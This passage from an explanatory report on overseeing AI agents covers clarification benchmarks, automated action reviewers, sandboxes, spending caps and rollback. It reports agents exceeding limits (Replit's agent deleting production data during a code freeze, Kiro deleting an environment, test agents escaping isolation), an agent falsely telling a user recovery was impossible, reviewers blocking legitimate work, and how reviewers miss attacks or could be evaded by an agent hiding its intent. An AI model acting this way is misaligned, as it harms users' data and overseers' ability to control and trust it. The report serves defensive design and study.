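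| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | None asked |

Gulati and colleagues classify GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but its 52% rate of asking doesn't establish this, because every request was missing something. An agent could complete some of the tasks anyway, so the ideal rate is below 100%, but it could easily be above 52%. Gemini 3 Flash is easier to judge because it never asked. All three models have newer successors, which may behave differently.

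*LHAW* offers better evidence of agents asking too many questions, because its judge model looked at what they asked. Among trials in which the agent asked something, the judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's trials and too little clarification in 31% of the Gemini models' trials. Across all models, it found too little clarification in 26% of these trials, and in 48% of those where the task failed. Poor questions may have caused some of those failures, but hard tasks could also produce both poor questions and failures.

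*AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several other experiments suggesting that models more often ask too little. In one, all ten models tended to ask too few questions, and the problem grew worse as a conversation went on. In another, when details that a tool call needed were removed, agents tended to invent them. A refund agent that makes up an order number could pay the wrong customer.

A test that counted only missed questions would reward an agent for asking about everything. *AgentAbstain* avoids this by pairing tasks in which the agent should hold back with versions in which it should go ahead. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, uses a combined score called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of questions that address a real obstacle, recall is the share of obstacles that the agent asks about, and

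Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has 10 obstacles. An agent that asks 40 questions and covers 8 of the obstacles has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.8, for a score of 0.32. An agent that asks 5 questions, each about a different obstacle, scores 0.67. The score weights precision and recall equally, so a company that fears a wrong payment much more than a wasted question might prefer the first agent.

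The obstacles in this benchmark become apparent only as the agent works. Some agents were confident in a wrong belief and never noticed a gap in what they knew. Others recognized that they were uncertain but made the error anyway, and others asked broad, imprecise questions. Training improved a fairly small model's questions and its success rate. The gains carried over to other kinds of task, so it seems that developers can train agents to ask good questions.

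### When an answer comes too late

Gulati and colleagues also measured how much an answer helps at different stages of a task. They prevented the agent from asking questions and supplied the missing information themselves after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. The tasks below come from MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark. The score is pass@3, or success in at least one of three attempts.

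| When the agent got the information | Goal was unclear | Data source was missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

In a simple model, an answer to the agent's question loses value as the agent works without it. If C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information, the answer is worth at most (1 − C) times what it was worth at the start. An agent that has based 60% of its work on the wrong goal can recover at most 40% of the value, and may recover less because it also has to repair what it has done.

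The figures strongly support asking about the goal early, but they are less clear about missing data sources. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about data sources stays useful until about halfway through, but most of the benefit had gone by 30%, when the score was only 0.03 higher than with no answer. Each average comes from just 5 to 28 combinations of model and task, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

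They also claim in their summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but one of their results contradicts this. On coding tasks with a missing rule or threshold, agents scored 0.56 without the information and 0.68 when it arrived after 90% of the expected actions.

When agents could choose when to ask, their first questions came on average 43% to 50% of the way through the session, which is late for a question about the goal. But an agent can't ask everything at the start, because some gaps appear only once it has looked at the files. A reasonable arrangement is for the agent to settle the goal before starting work, ask further questions as it finds gaps, and always ask before taking an irreversible action.

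### When nobody answers

The refund agent might send its question at 6:05 p.m., just after the clerk has gone home. The harness needs a rule for unanswered questions, with a time limit that the agent can't change. The harness can keep the agent waiting, apply a safe default or end the run.

The agent can wait for a person's answer before issuing a refund that the customer can just as well receive tomorrow. Luo and Leon-Garcia's design includes such checkpoints, where the run pauses until a person gives permission or clarifies something. During the wait, another clerk may pay the refund or the customer may decide to keep the chair, so the agent should check the order again after it gets the answer.

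While the agent waits for a person's answer, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on that answer. It should not guess the answer and carry on with the rest, because if the guess is wrong it may have to undo hours of work.

Waiting for an answer can do damage. Suppose a server's disk is filling up overnight and the agent asks whether it may delete old logs. If it waits until morning, the server may crash. Moving the logs to other storage is a good default because it frees the space and keeps the logs available. In general, a safe default is an action that someone can reverse and that the user has accepted in advance.

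Letting the agent go ahead if nobody replies is rarely safe. If its guesses are right 70% of the time and 20 questions go unanswered overnight, it will make about six mistakes. A timer that ends in approval also removes the need for anyone's consent, so an attacker who had diverted the agent could get a payment through by requesting it at 3 a.m. The harness can instead pass the question to a second person and treat silence from both as a refusal.

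Ending the run makes sense if there is no safe default and waiting would tie up something that other people need, such as a locked database. The harness should save the work, release the lock, and leave a note of the unanswered question and what the agent had done. For some tasks, stopping partway may be worse than either finishing or never starting, such as when an agent has moved half the customer records to a new system. In these tasks, the agent should ask its questions before it makes any changes.

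## Using a second model to approve or block actions

When nobody is available to answer a permission prompt, the harness can send it to a second model. This model decides within moments at any hour, and in Anthropic's tests it blocked as large a share of dangerous commands late in a session as early on. But it may lack the facts that make an action harmful, or misread a request the same way the agent did.

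Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example. Anthropic began making it the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, all interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode by default.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode sends only some actions to the reviewer:

| Tier | Actions | Decision |
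|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user's own narrow rules allow | Allowed automatically |
| 2 | Creating and editing files inside the project folder | Allowed automatically |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and starting helper agents | The reviewer allows or blocks |

Anthropic explains that users can also write rules that always refuse an action or always require a person's approval, and the harness applies these before the action reaches the reviewer. Auto mode ignores a user's broadest permissions, such as a rule allowing any Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the reviewer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a downloaded project's settings file specifies no permission checks, the session starts with manual approval instead.

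The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the system in March 2026. It checks each action in up to two stages. First, a fast filter reads the session and produces a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is "no", the action runs. If it is "yes", the model reads the same text again and reasons about it before making a final decision. This reasoning takes more time and compute, but most actions pass the fast filter, so it runs only for the few that are flagged.

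The reviewer's instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running untrusted code and skipping review on shared systems. The reviewer checks an action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, then against what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. The reviewer also has to judge what a command will do, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer has to consider what the script contains.

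### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations and the results that tools return.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. An agent about to delete a branch might write that the branch is definitely its own, and the reviewer might accept that claim if it could read it. Anthropic also hides tool results, because they are the main route for prompt injection. If a web page contains instructions to send passwords to an outside address, the reviewer doesn't see the page, but it does see the command that sends the passwords and the user's messages, which don't request it. A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

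Review by a second model works well when the user's request and the agent's command clearly conflict. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account. The reviewer could detect the mismatch from the request and the command alone.

A reviewer that can't see tool outputs works less well when it needs a fact from one. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation to protect the reviewer against prompt injection. Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, but the reviewer then did worse on overeager actions. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions the user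 had plainly requested.

Anthropic has since given the reviewer more of the information it needs. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, the reviewer's input now includes which changes are at risk. Before the agent uploads code, the input includes whether the destination is public or private.

### "Clean up old branches"

A branch is a separate line of work in a code project. Local branches are on the user's own computer, and remote branches are on a server that colleagues usually share. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them.

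Under auto mode's rules, listing the branches should pass the fast filter because it changes nothing. The deletion is also a shell command, so it goes to the reviewer too, and the fast filter should flag it because it destroys shared data. In the reasoning stage, a rule against irreversible destruction applies, and no exception covers the command. The user's message doesn't mention remote branches. Anthropic says auto mode would block the deletion, since the request was vague and the user may have meant only local branches.

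The harness then reports the block to the agent, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around it. The agent could delete only the local branches, or show the user a list and ask for confirmation. If the user replies "yes, delete those six from the server", the reviewer receives that message and can allow the command. Since August 2026, a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, have stayed blocked in auto mode even if the user asks for them.

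After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and hands control to the user. If the session is running without a user, the harness ends it.

The agent could also give the job of deleting the remote branches to a helper agent. The helper's instruction, "delete these remote branches", would look like a request from the user. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the agent hands it over, while the user's original words are still visible. It also reviews the helper's actions when the helper finishes, but it can then only add a warning to the results.

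### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions. The first column is the false-alarm rate, and the other two are miss rates:

| | 10,000 real tool calls | 52 real overeager actions | 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the fast filter has flagged, so it can release those actions but can't catch any that the filter missed. On these figures, it released about 95% of the flagged harmless actions and about 11% of the flagged overeager ones. This cut the number of blocks per 10,000 ordinary calls from 850 to 40.

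Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much a harmful action costs. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and each needless block costs $0.50 in delay. The reasoning stage then saves more than it loses as long as the average harmful action costs less than about $3,900. Where harmful actions cost more, as with changes to a live database, a company would do better to accept the fast filter's decision and the extra blocks.

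The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same 52 actions to tune the fast filter, which may have made its 6.6% figure look better than it would on new cases.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

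Later tests gave lower miss rates. The reviewer missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded, but a researcher later reported a successful attack.

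### Harm in flagged sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It used sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

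This comparison is closer to real work than the experiment with testers, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so its users had opted in, perhaps for different kinds of tasks.

The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of which involved serious harm. If the systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, including all 20 harmful ones in each, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally harmful. This could happen if, for example, a block by the reviewer made a session more likely to be flagged. The comparison could also understate auto mode's advantage if people used it for longer tasks, which have more opportunities for harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions there were in either group, so outsiders can't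 check.

### A test of ambiguous requests

An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a far higher miss rate. It tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests about running software and servers. The requests varied in how precisely they were worded, how many things they covered, and whether they concerned a test system or a live one. For each request, a fixed rule determined what the agent was allowed to change. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" allowed changes only to that user's jobs for that ticket.

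The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. By the fixed rules, 142 of them were unsafe, and auto mode allowed 115 of those, or 81%:

| Task | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel old computing jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Delete old stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Delete old branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restart failing services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
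| All tasks | 115 of 142 | 22 of 111 |

About 11 of the 64 percentage points between the 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% come from actions the reviewer never received. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review, and 51 of those were unsafe. Without these edits, the miss rate is 70%.

The file edits were also partly a result of how the test was built. Its simulated systems kept their lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the list directly. In many real projects, editing a local list wouldn't delete anything from a server. But some companies control their servers through files in a project folder, and an edit there could cause real damage if it took effect before anyone reviewed it.

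The choice of tasks probably matters more. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side under similar names. For example, one request allowed the agent to cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. A reviewer that can't see the list of jobs and their owners has little chance of telling these apart. In the branch task, the reviewer often questioned commands that deleted several branches at once but rarely flagged one that deleted a colleague's single branch.

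The two studies also define harm differently. Anthropic's sample consists of actions that somebody objected to. AmPermBench counts any action outside the fixed rule as unsafe, even if it affects only a test system and the user might not have minded. People don't always agree on what a request authorizes. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged 106 changes that an agent might make to office data, and for 28 of them there was no clear majority on whether the change was authorized. The majority agreed with the benchmark's answer key in 72 of the other 78 cases, and in the remaining six the key prohibited a change that most judges would have allowed. A strict rule therefore probably overstates the harm somewhat, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

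Ji and colleagues also ran the requests without any permission checks. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely this way and 42 with auto mode. They ran each request only once in each mode, so the difference could be due to chance. They tested the April 2026 version of auto mode, before Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the code it was protecting.

They don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's, since it measures performance on a different kind of work. A company could treat the two figures as miss rates for different kinds of mistake. If a fifth of its agent's harmful actions came from ambiguous requests like these and the rest resembled Anthropic's sample, auto mode would miss about 30% of all the harmful actions.

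### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex runs in a sandbox, and Auto-review approves or refuses its requests to act outside the sandbox, such as by contacting a website or changing a file in another folder. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. After the refusals, the agent found a safer alternative 4 times and stopped to ask the user 3 times.

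The two systems differ mainly in what they send to the reviewer and what the reviewer sees:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What gets reviewed | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to act outside the sandbox |
| User's messages | Visible | Visible |
| Agent's messages to the user | Hidden | Visible |
| Tool results | Hidden | Visible where relevant |
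| When the harness stops the agent | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can also look up missing facts for itself, although it rarely does. It could therefore check who owns "job abc123", which auto mode's reviewer can't do from what it is shown. On the other hand, it sees the agent's own account of its work and any malicious text in the tool results, both of which Anthropic's design keeps out. (The agent's private reasoning stays hidden in both systems.)

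A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then reassesses the action with this approval included, but can still refuse if the company's policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved. People approve many dangerous commands, so some of the 0.9% it refused may have been correct refusals rather than false alarms. On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of three kinds of prompt injection. The injection figure fell to 90.2% when the tests included attacks that delete or tamper with data, though the researchers judged most of the extra misses not serious enough to block. None of these rates is directly comparable with auto mode's 17% miss rate, which comes from real actions.

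In the prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex with Auto-review, compared with none against auto mode. Most of this difference seems to come from the agents, because with no reviewer, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against the OpenAI model and 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's. On those numbers, Auto-review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review after the test, so the current rate may be different.

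Trębacz and colleagues report that their own testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused. They also warn that Auto-review doesn't defend against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because such an agent could make a harmful request look ordinary or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### Diagnosing a failure and preventing one

A company might choose its reviewer by giving several models the records of failed runs and asking what went wrong. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether models that do well at this also do well at stopping failures as they happen. The researchers built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents running on small models issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. They kept 62 runs in which the agent failed consistently.

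To test diagnosis, the researchers showed a model the whole record of a failed run and told it that the run had failed. The model had to choose one step and one replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue alone five times. They repeated this with the agent's original action and subtracted that success rate from the first, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. If the agent succeeded in 80% of runs with the correction and 20% without it, the model scored 60 points.

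The 13 models tested scored between 32 and 51 points, and no difference between any two was statistically reliable. Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model.

For live oversight, five models reviewed the same 62 runs along with 25 that were going to succeed, without knowing which were which. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the model could let it proceed or replace it. It could intervene only once per run. The net score below covers all 87 runs and deducts 5 points for each intervention:

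| Model | Diagnosis afterwards | Live, failing runs | Needless interventions | Net live score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | 43.5 | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at diagnosis but had the lowest live score. Its score fell by 14.5 points between the two tests, while the other three models that took both showed no reliable difference. One likely reason is that it tended to intervene early. In 81% of the failing runs, it made the agent read a document or record instead of correcting the pending action, and the agent could then repeat its original mistake.

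Each of the five models intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but choosing the right moment and the right correction was harder. A reviewer that can only block might do worse than these scores suggest, because blocking a wrong refund doesn't make the agent issue the right one.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a small model that anyone can download, so live review may not need the most expensive model. But Flash produced about 8,700 tokens of reasoning and answer per check, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Runs averaged nine checks each, so the extra tokens could make Flash slow.

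The study supports testing a reviewer on live decisions, but it isn't a good basis for choosing which model to buy. It covers one simulated business, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. All the failures were accidental, so the scores don't indicate how well these models would stop an attacker. The gap between diagnosing failures and preventing them was reliable for only one model.

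### Errors the agent and reviewer share

A reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the agent. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions. If the reviewer misses 17% of them regardless of cause, 17 get through. But if 40 of the 100 come from a misunderstanding the reviewer shares, it will miss all 40 and 17% of the other 60, so about 50 will get through.

A reviewer is more likely to repeat the agent's mistake when both are the same model. The agent in AmPermBench was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and so was the reviewer in Anthropic's March description. If that model takes "clean up my stale jobs" to include a colleague's job, it may make the same assumption when it reviews the command. The study didn't test a different reviewer with the same agent, so it can't show how much using the same model contributed to the misses.

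ReplayRCA provides some evidence that a reviewer from another company could catch some errors that the agent's own model would miss. Although the 13 models it tested came from seven companies, two models diagnosing the same failure chose the same step 62% of the time. But the models didn't all fail on the same cases. The best single model's corrections led to success in 55.8% of continuations, while choosing the best correction from any model for each failure would have raised this to 72.3%. A company couldn't achieve that in practice, because it wouldn't know in advance which correction was best.

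An agent and its reviewer can make the same mistake if they rely on the same information, even when they are different models. If the agent reads an outdated refund policy and the reviewer sees only that policy, both will approve the wrong amount. The reviewer could avoid this by looking up the current policy itself. Ordinary software is more dependable for checking simple facts. For example, a program can compare a branch's owner with the user's name and pass the result to the reviewer.

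### When the reviewer blocks too much

An unnecessary block often does little harm, because the agent can try another approach. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable solution without help after more than half of refusals. In ReplayRCA, intervening in runs that were going to succeed did no measurable harm on average. Most of those interventions replaced one refund or email with another, and the agent still finished the task.

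Other needless blocks are much more serious. In AmPermBench, auto mode blocked 13 of 40 legitimate attempts to restart failing services. In a real company, customers might be unable to use a service until someone restarted it. False alarms were also more common on live systems (35%) than on test systems (9%), and delays do more harm on live systems.

Frequent false alarms can also end an unattended run. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions at random, it will block three in a row about once in every 16 million actions. Its false-alarm rate on the AmPermBench actions it received was 31.9%, and at that rate it would block three in a row after about 44 actions on average. In practice, blocks would cluster because an agent often retries something similar, so the run could end sooner.

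To find out whether its reviewer is stopping harmful actions, a company has to have someone examine a sample of the blocked actions, because the number of blocks also includes false alarms. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is working. But a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce the same result with no harmful actions if each session sent about 26 actions to the reviewer.

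People turn off a check that gets in their way too often. OpenAI reached this conclusion with a model that reviews code, so it chose to let the model find slightly fewer problems in exchange for fewer false alarms. The same reasoning applies to a model that reviews an agent's actions, because a user who turns it off loses all of its protection.

Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm some high-risk actions instead of blocking them. This would have let legitimate restarts go ahead, but it brings back the weaknesses of human approval, since the paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands that the reviewer blocked. Users might read the prompt more carefully if it gave the reviewer's reason for objecting, and a company could test this with planted errors.

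## Limiting what an agent can damage and undoing what it does

A clerk or an automated reviewer has to recognize a harmful action to stop it, and both miss some. Other protections limit or undo harm without anyone having to recognize it in advance. If the refund agent's payment account allows at most $500 per transfer, the agent can't send a stranger $5,000 in one transfer, whether it misread the policy or an attacker diverted it. If the agent damages the customer database, the shop can restore an earlier copy after someone notices the damage.

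In *GoEX* (2024), an early paper advocating this approach, Patil, Zhang and colleagues argued that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than before. They concluded that software should let people undo an agent's actions and confine the damage from actions they can't undo.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

A sandbox limits an agent's actions regardless of what the agent intends. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that gives each command read access to the system files it needs and write access to one temporary folder. A command that tries to delete a file outside that folder fails. The prototype also blocks the network by default. If a tool needs the network, its requests go through a proxy, a relay program that contacts only the addresses on a list.

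Narrow credentials also limit what an agent can do in outside systems. A credential is a password or access key that determines what its holder can do in another system. The refund agent could have a key that lets it read orders and create refunds but not delete orders or change a customer's bank details. An agent that runs under its user's account has all of that user's permissions, including many the task doesn't need. Broader keys also have to be stored where the agent can't read them, because an agent that gets a login error may look for other credentials.

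An agent that develops software needs to be able to make mistakes safely, so it should work on a test database with invented customers. Its credentials should not work on the production database, which serves real customers. Telling the agent to stay away from production is a much weaker safeguard, because the agent can still access it.

A sandbox limits where an agent can act, but it does not prevent mistakes inside those limits. In one of Chen and colleagues' test cases, a cleanup command deleted many files, all in a folder the agent was allowed to change. Such a folder should contain only files the user can restore or does not need.

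### Caps and automatic shutoffs

Rate caps and spending caps set a maximum loss. If the refund agent can issue at most 20 refunds an hour, each for at most $100, it can lose at most $2,000 an hour. Over 14 unattended hours that is still $28,000, so the shop also needs a daily cap. That cap has to cover all the agents together, because ten helper agents with separate $5,000 caps could pay out $50,000.

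An automatic shutoff, often called a circuit breaker, stops the agent when some measurement crosses a limit. The limit is hard to choose. Suppose a shop's agent normally pays 10 refunds an hour, around the clock, and customers ask independently of one another. A shutoff at 20 refunds an hour would stop the agent by chance about 30 times a year, and one at 30 would almost never do so. But customers sometimes ask for the same reason. A faulty batch of chairs, for example, could triple the number of legitimate refunds in an afternoon and trigger even the higher limit. The shutoff should also stop payments if its own counter breaks, because otherwise the agent would have no limit and nobody would notice.

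### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change.

The agent was working in development but had access to the production database, and the freeze didn't block its commands. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible". He announced that Replit was automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system, and building a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separate databases would have prevented this deletion even if the agent had ignored its instructions.

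Lemkin got the data back, even though the agent had told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent was wrong and "the rollback did work". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* records that the false claim delayed recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account of what it had done.

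A user needs a way to restore data that doesn't go through the agent, and should practice using it before an emergency. The saved copies also need separate credentials, because an agent with permission to delete them could make recovery impossible.

### The AWS outage

The second incident is disputed. The Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in mid-December 2025. According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter and said the interruption involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro reportedly chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. An Amazon employee quoted by The Stack said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

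Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access, and says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It describes the event as very limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions and leading to no customer inquiries. The service, AWS Cost Explorer, shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted, and its statement doesn't mention any lost data. Amazon also denies that the second event in the newspaper's report affected AWS. A spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

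The access problem is clearer than who was to blame. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, an aggregator's summary of press coverage, reports that the coding agent Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

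Both explanations could be true, because a role that is too broad makes a harmful deletion possible and an agent can then choose it. Gizmodo reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". To test that claim, we would need to know how often engineers with the same access make a similar mistake, and Amazon hasn't published that figure. Either way, a narrower role would have protected the service from both people and agents.

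### When isolation fails

In July 2026, it emerged that agents being tested at two AI companies had reached real outside systems. OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

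These agents were taking cybersecurity tests, so they had more reason to break into systems than a refund agent would, and more skill at doing it. But both companies knew far more about containing agents than a typical shop does, and their isolation still failed.

A company should test its isolation before relying on it. For example, an engineer could run a harmless program inside the sandbox that tries to contact a server the company owns, read a file outside the permitted folder, and log in to the production database. All three attempts should fail, and the engineer can check the server's log to confirm that nothing arrived. The company should repeat the test after every change to the configuration. Since the test covers only the routes somebody has thought of, the company should also monitor traffic from outside the sandbox, where the agent can't interfere with the monitoring.

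### Snapshots and version control

Recovery deals with the damage that limits don't prevent. The simplest form is restoring a snapshot, which is a saved state of the system. Its usefulness depends on how much recent work the restoration loses and how long it takes. If the shop receives 40 orders an hour, restoring an hourly snapshot could lose up to 40 orders, and restoring a nightly one could lose a whole day's orders.

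Programmers usually rely on version control, which keeps a history of changes to a project's files, but it often restores less than they expect. Chen and colleagues ran five scenarios three times each. In each run, an agent took a bad step, the software tried to undo it, and a test checked whether work could continue. Git, the standard version control system, passed none of the 15 tests with its ordinary restore command, which left a median of 73 differences behind. The agent's new files survived because Git ignores files that nobody has added to its history. Deleting those files as well raised the result to 12 out of 15, and the remaining failures came from a scenario in which file permissions had changed. Cordon, which records changes as the agent makes them, passed all 15 tests and took a median of about 4 milliseconds to undo a step.

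After files are restored, running programs may no longer match them. A test server, for example, may hold settings in memory from a file that no longer exists. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves files and running programs together. In the coding runs studied, an average step changed about 12% of the programs' memory and only 0.005% of the file data, so the system saves only the changes. Saving took about 11 milliseconds and restoring about 2, compared with 1,072 and 425 milliseconds for an existing sandbox called E2B. This is fast enough for the harness to save the state before every step.

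### Changing a copy first

With a snapshot, the agent's mistake takes effect and somebody reverses it. An alternative is to let the agent work on a copy and apply its changes only after they pass a set of checks. Suppose the shop asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records:

1. At 2:00 p.m. the harness copies the production database. The agent's credentials work only on the copy.
2. The agent finds 212 pairs of duplicates. In each pair, it moves all the orders to one record and deletes the other.
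3. Tests run on the copy. Every order must still belong to an existing customer, and customers' store credit must still total $18,400.
4. Software lists the differences from the original, which are 212 deleted records and 212 changed ones. A rule would reject more than 300 deletions, and a clerk examines a sample of the pairs.
5. The harness checks whether any of these records has changed in production since 2:00. One customer has updated her address, so the agent redoes that merge with the new address.
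6. The harness commits the changes, meaning that it applies them to the production database. It sends them as a single transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do.
7. The connection fails after 90 merges. The database undoes those 90, which returns production to its state before the commit, and the harness can try again.

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends this rule to an agent's whole run. The run commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves invariants such as the total store credit. Otherwise, the software undoes or compensates for the run's effects.

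The checks in steps 3 and 4 can still miss an error. If the agent merges the records of a father and son who share a name and address, the checks pass because every order still has an owner and the credit still adds up. If the shop discovers the mistake a week later, restoring the 2:00 copy would erase a week of orders. To reverse only that merge, the shop needs a record of the old values for each merge.

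### An email sent midway

Suppose the agent also emails each customer as it merges the records: "Your two accounts are now one. Please log in with this address." It has sent all 212 emails by the time the connection fails in step 7. The rollback restores the database, but 212 people have been told about a merge that didn't happen, and some of them can't log in. The next attempt may email them again. If the harness restored the agent's own records along with the database, those records won't show that the first emails went out.

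The solution is to hold the emails in an outbox until the database has committed the changes. In the meantime, the harness tells the agent that they are waiting. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, tested this with emails that should never have gone out, because the task had failed, timed out or become invalid for another reason. Each method had 500 chances to send one:

| Method | Invalid emails sent |
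|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
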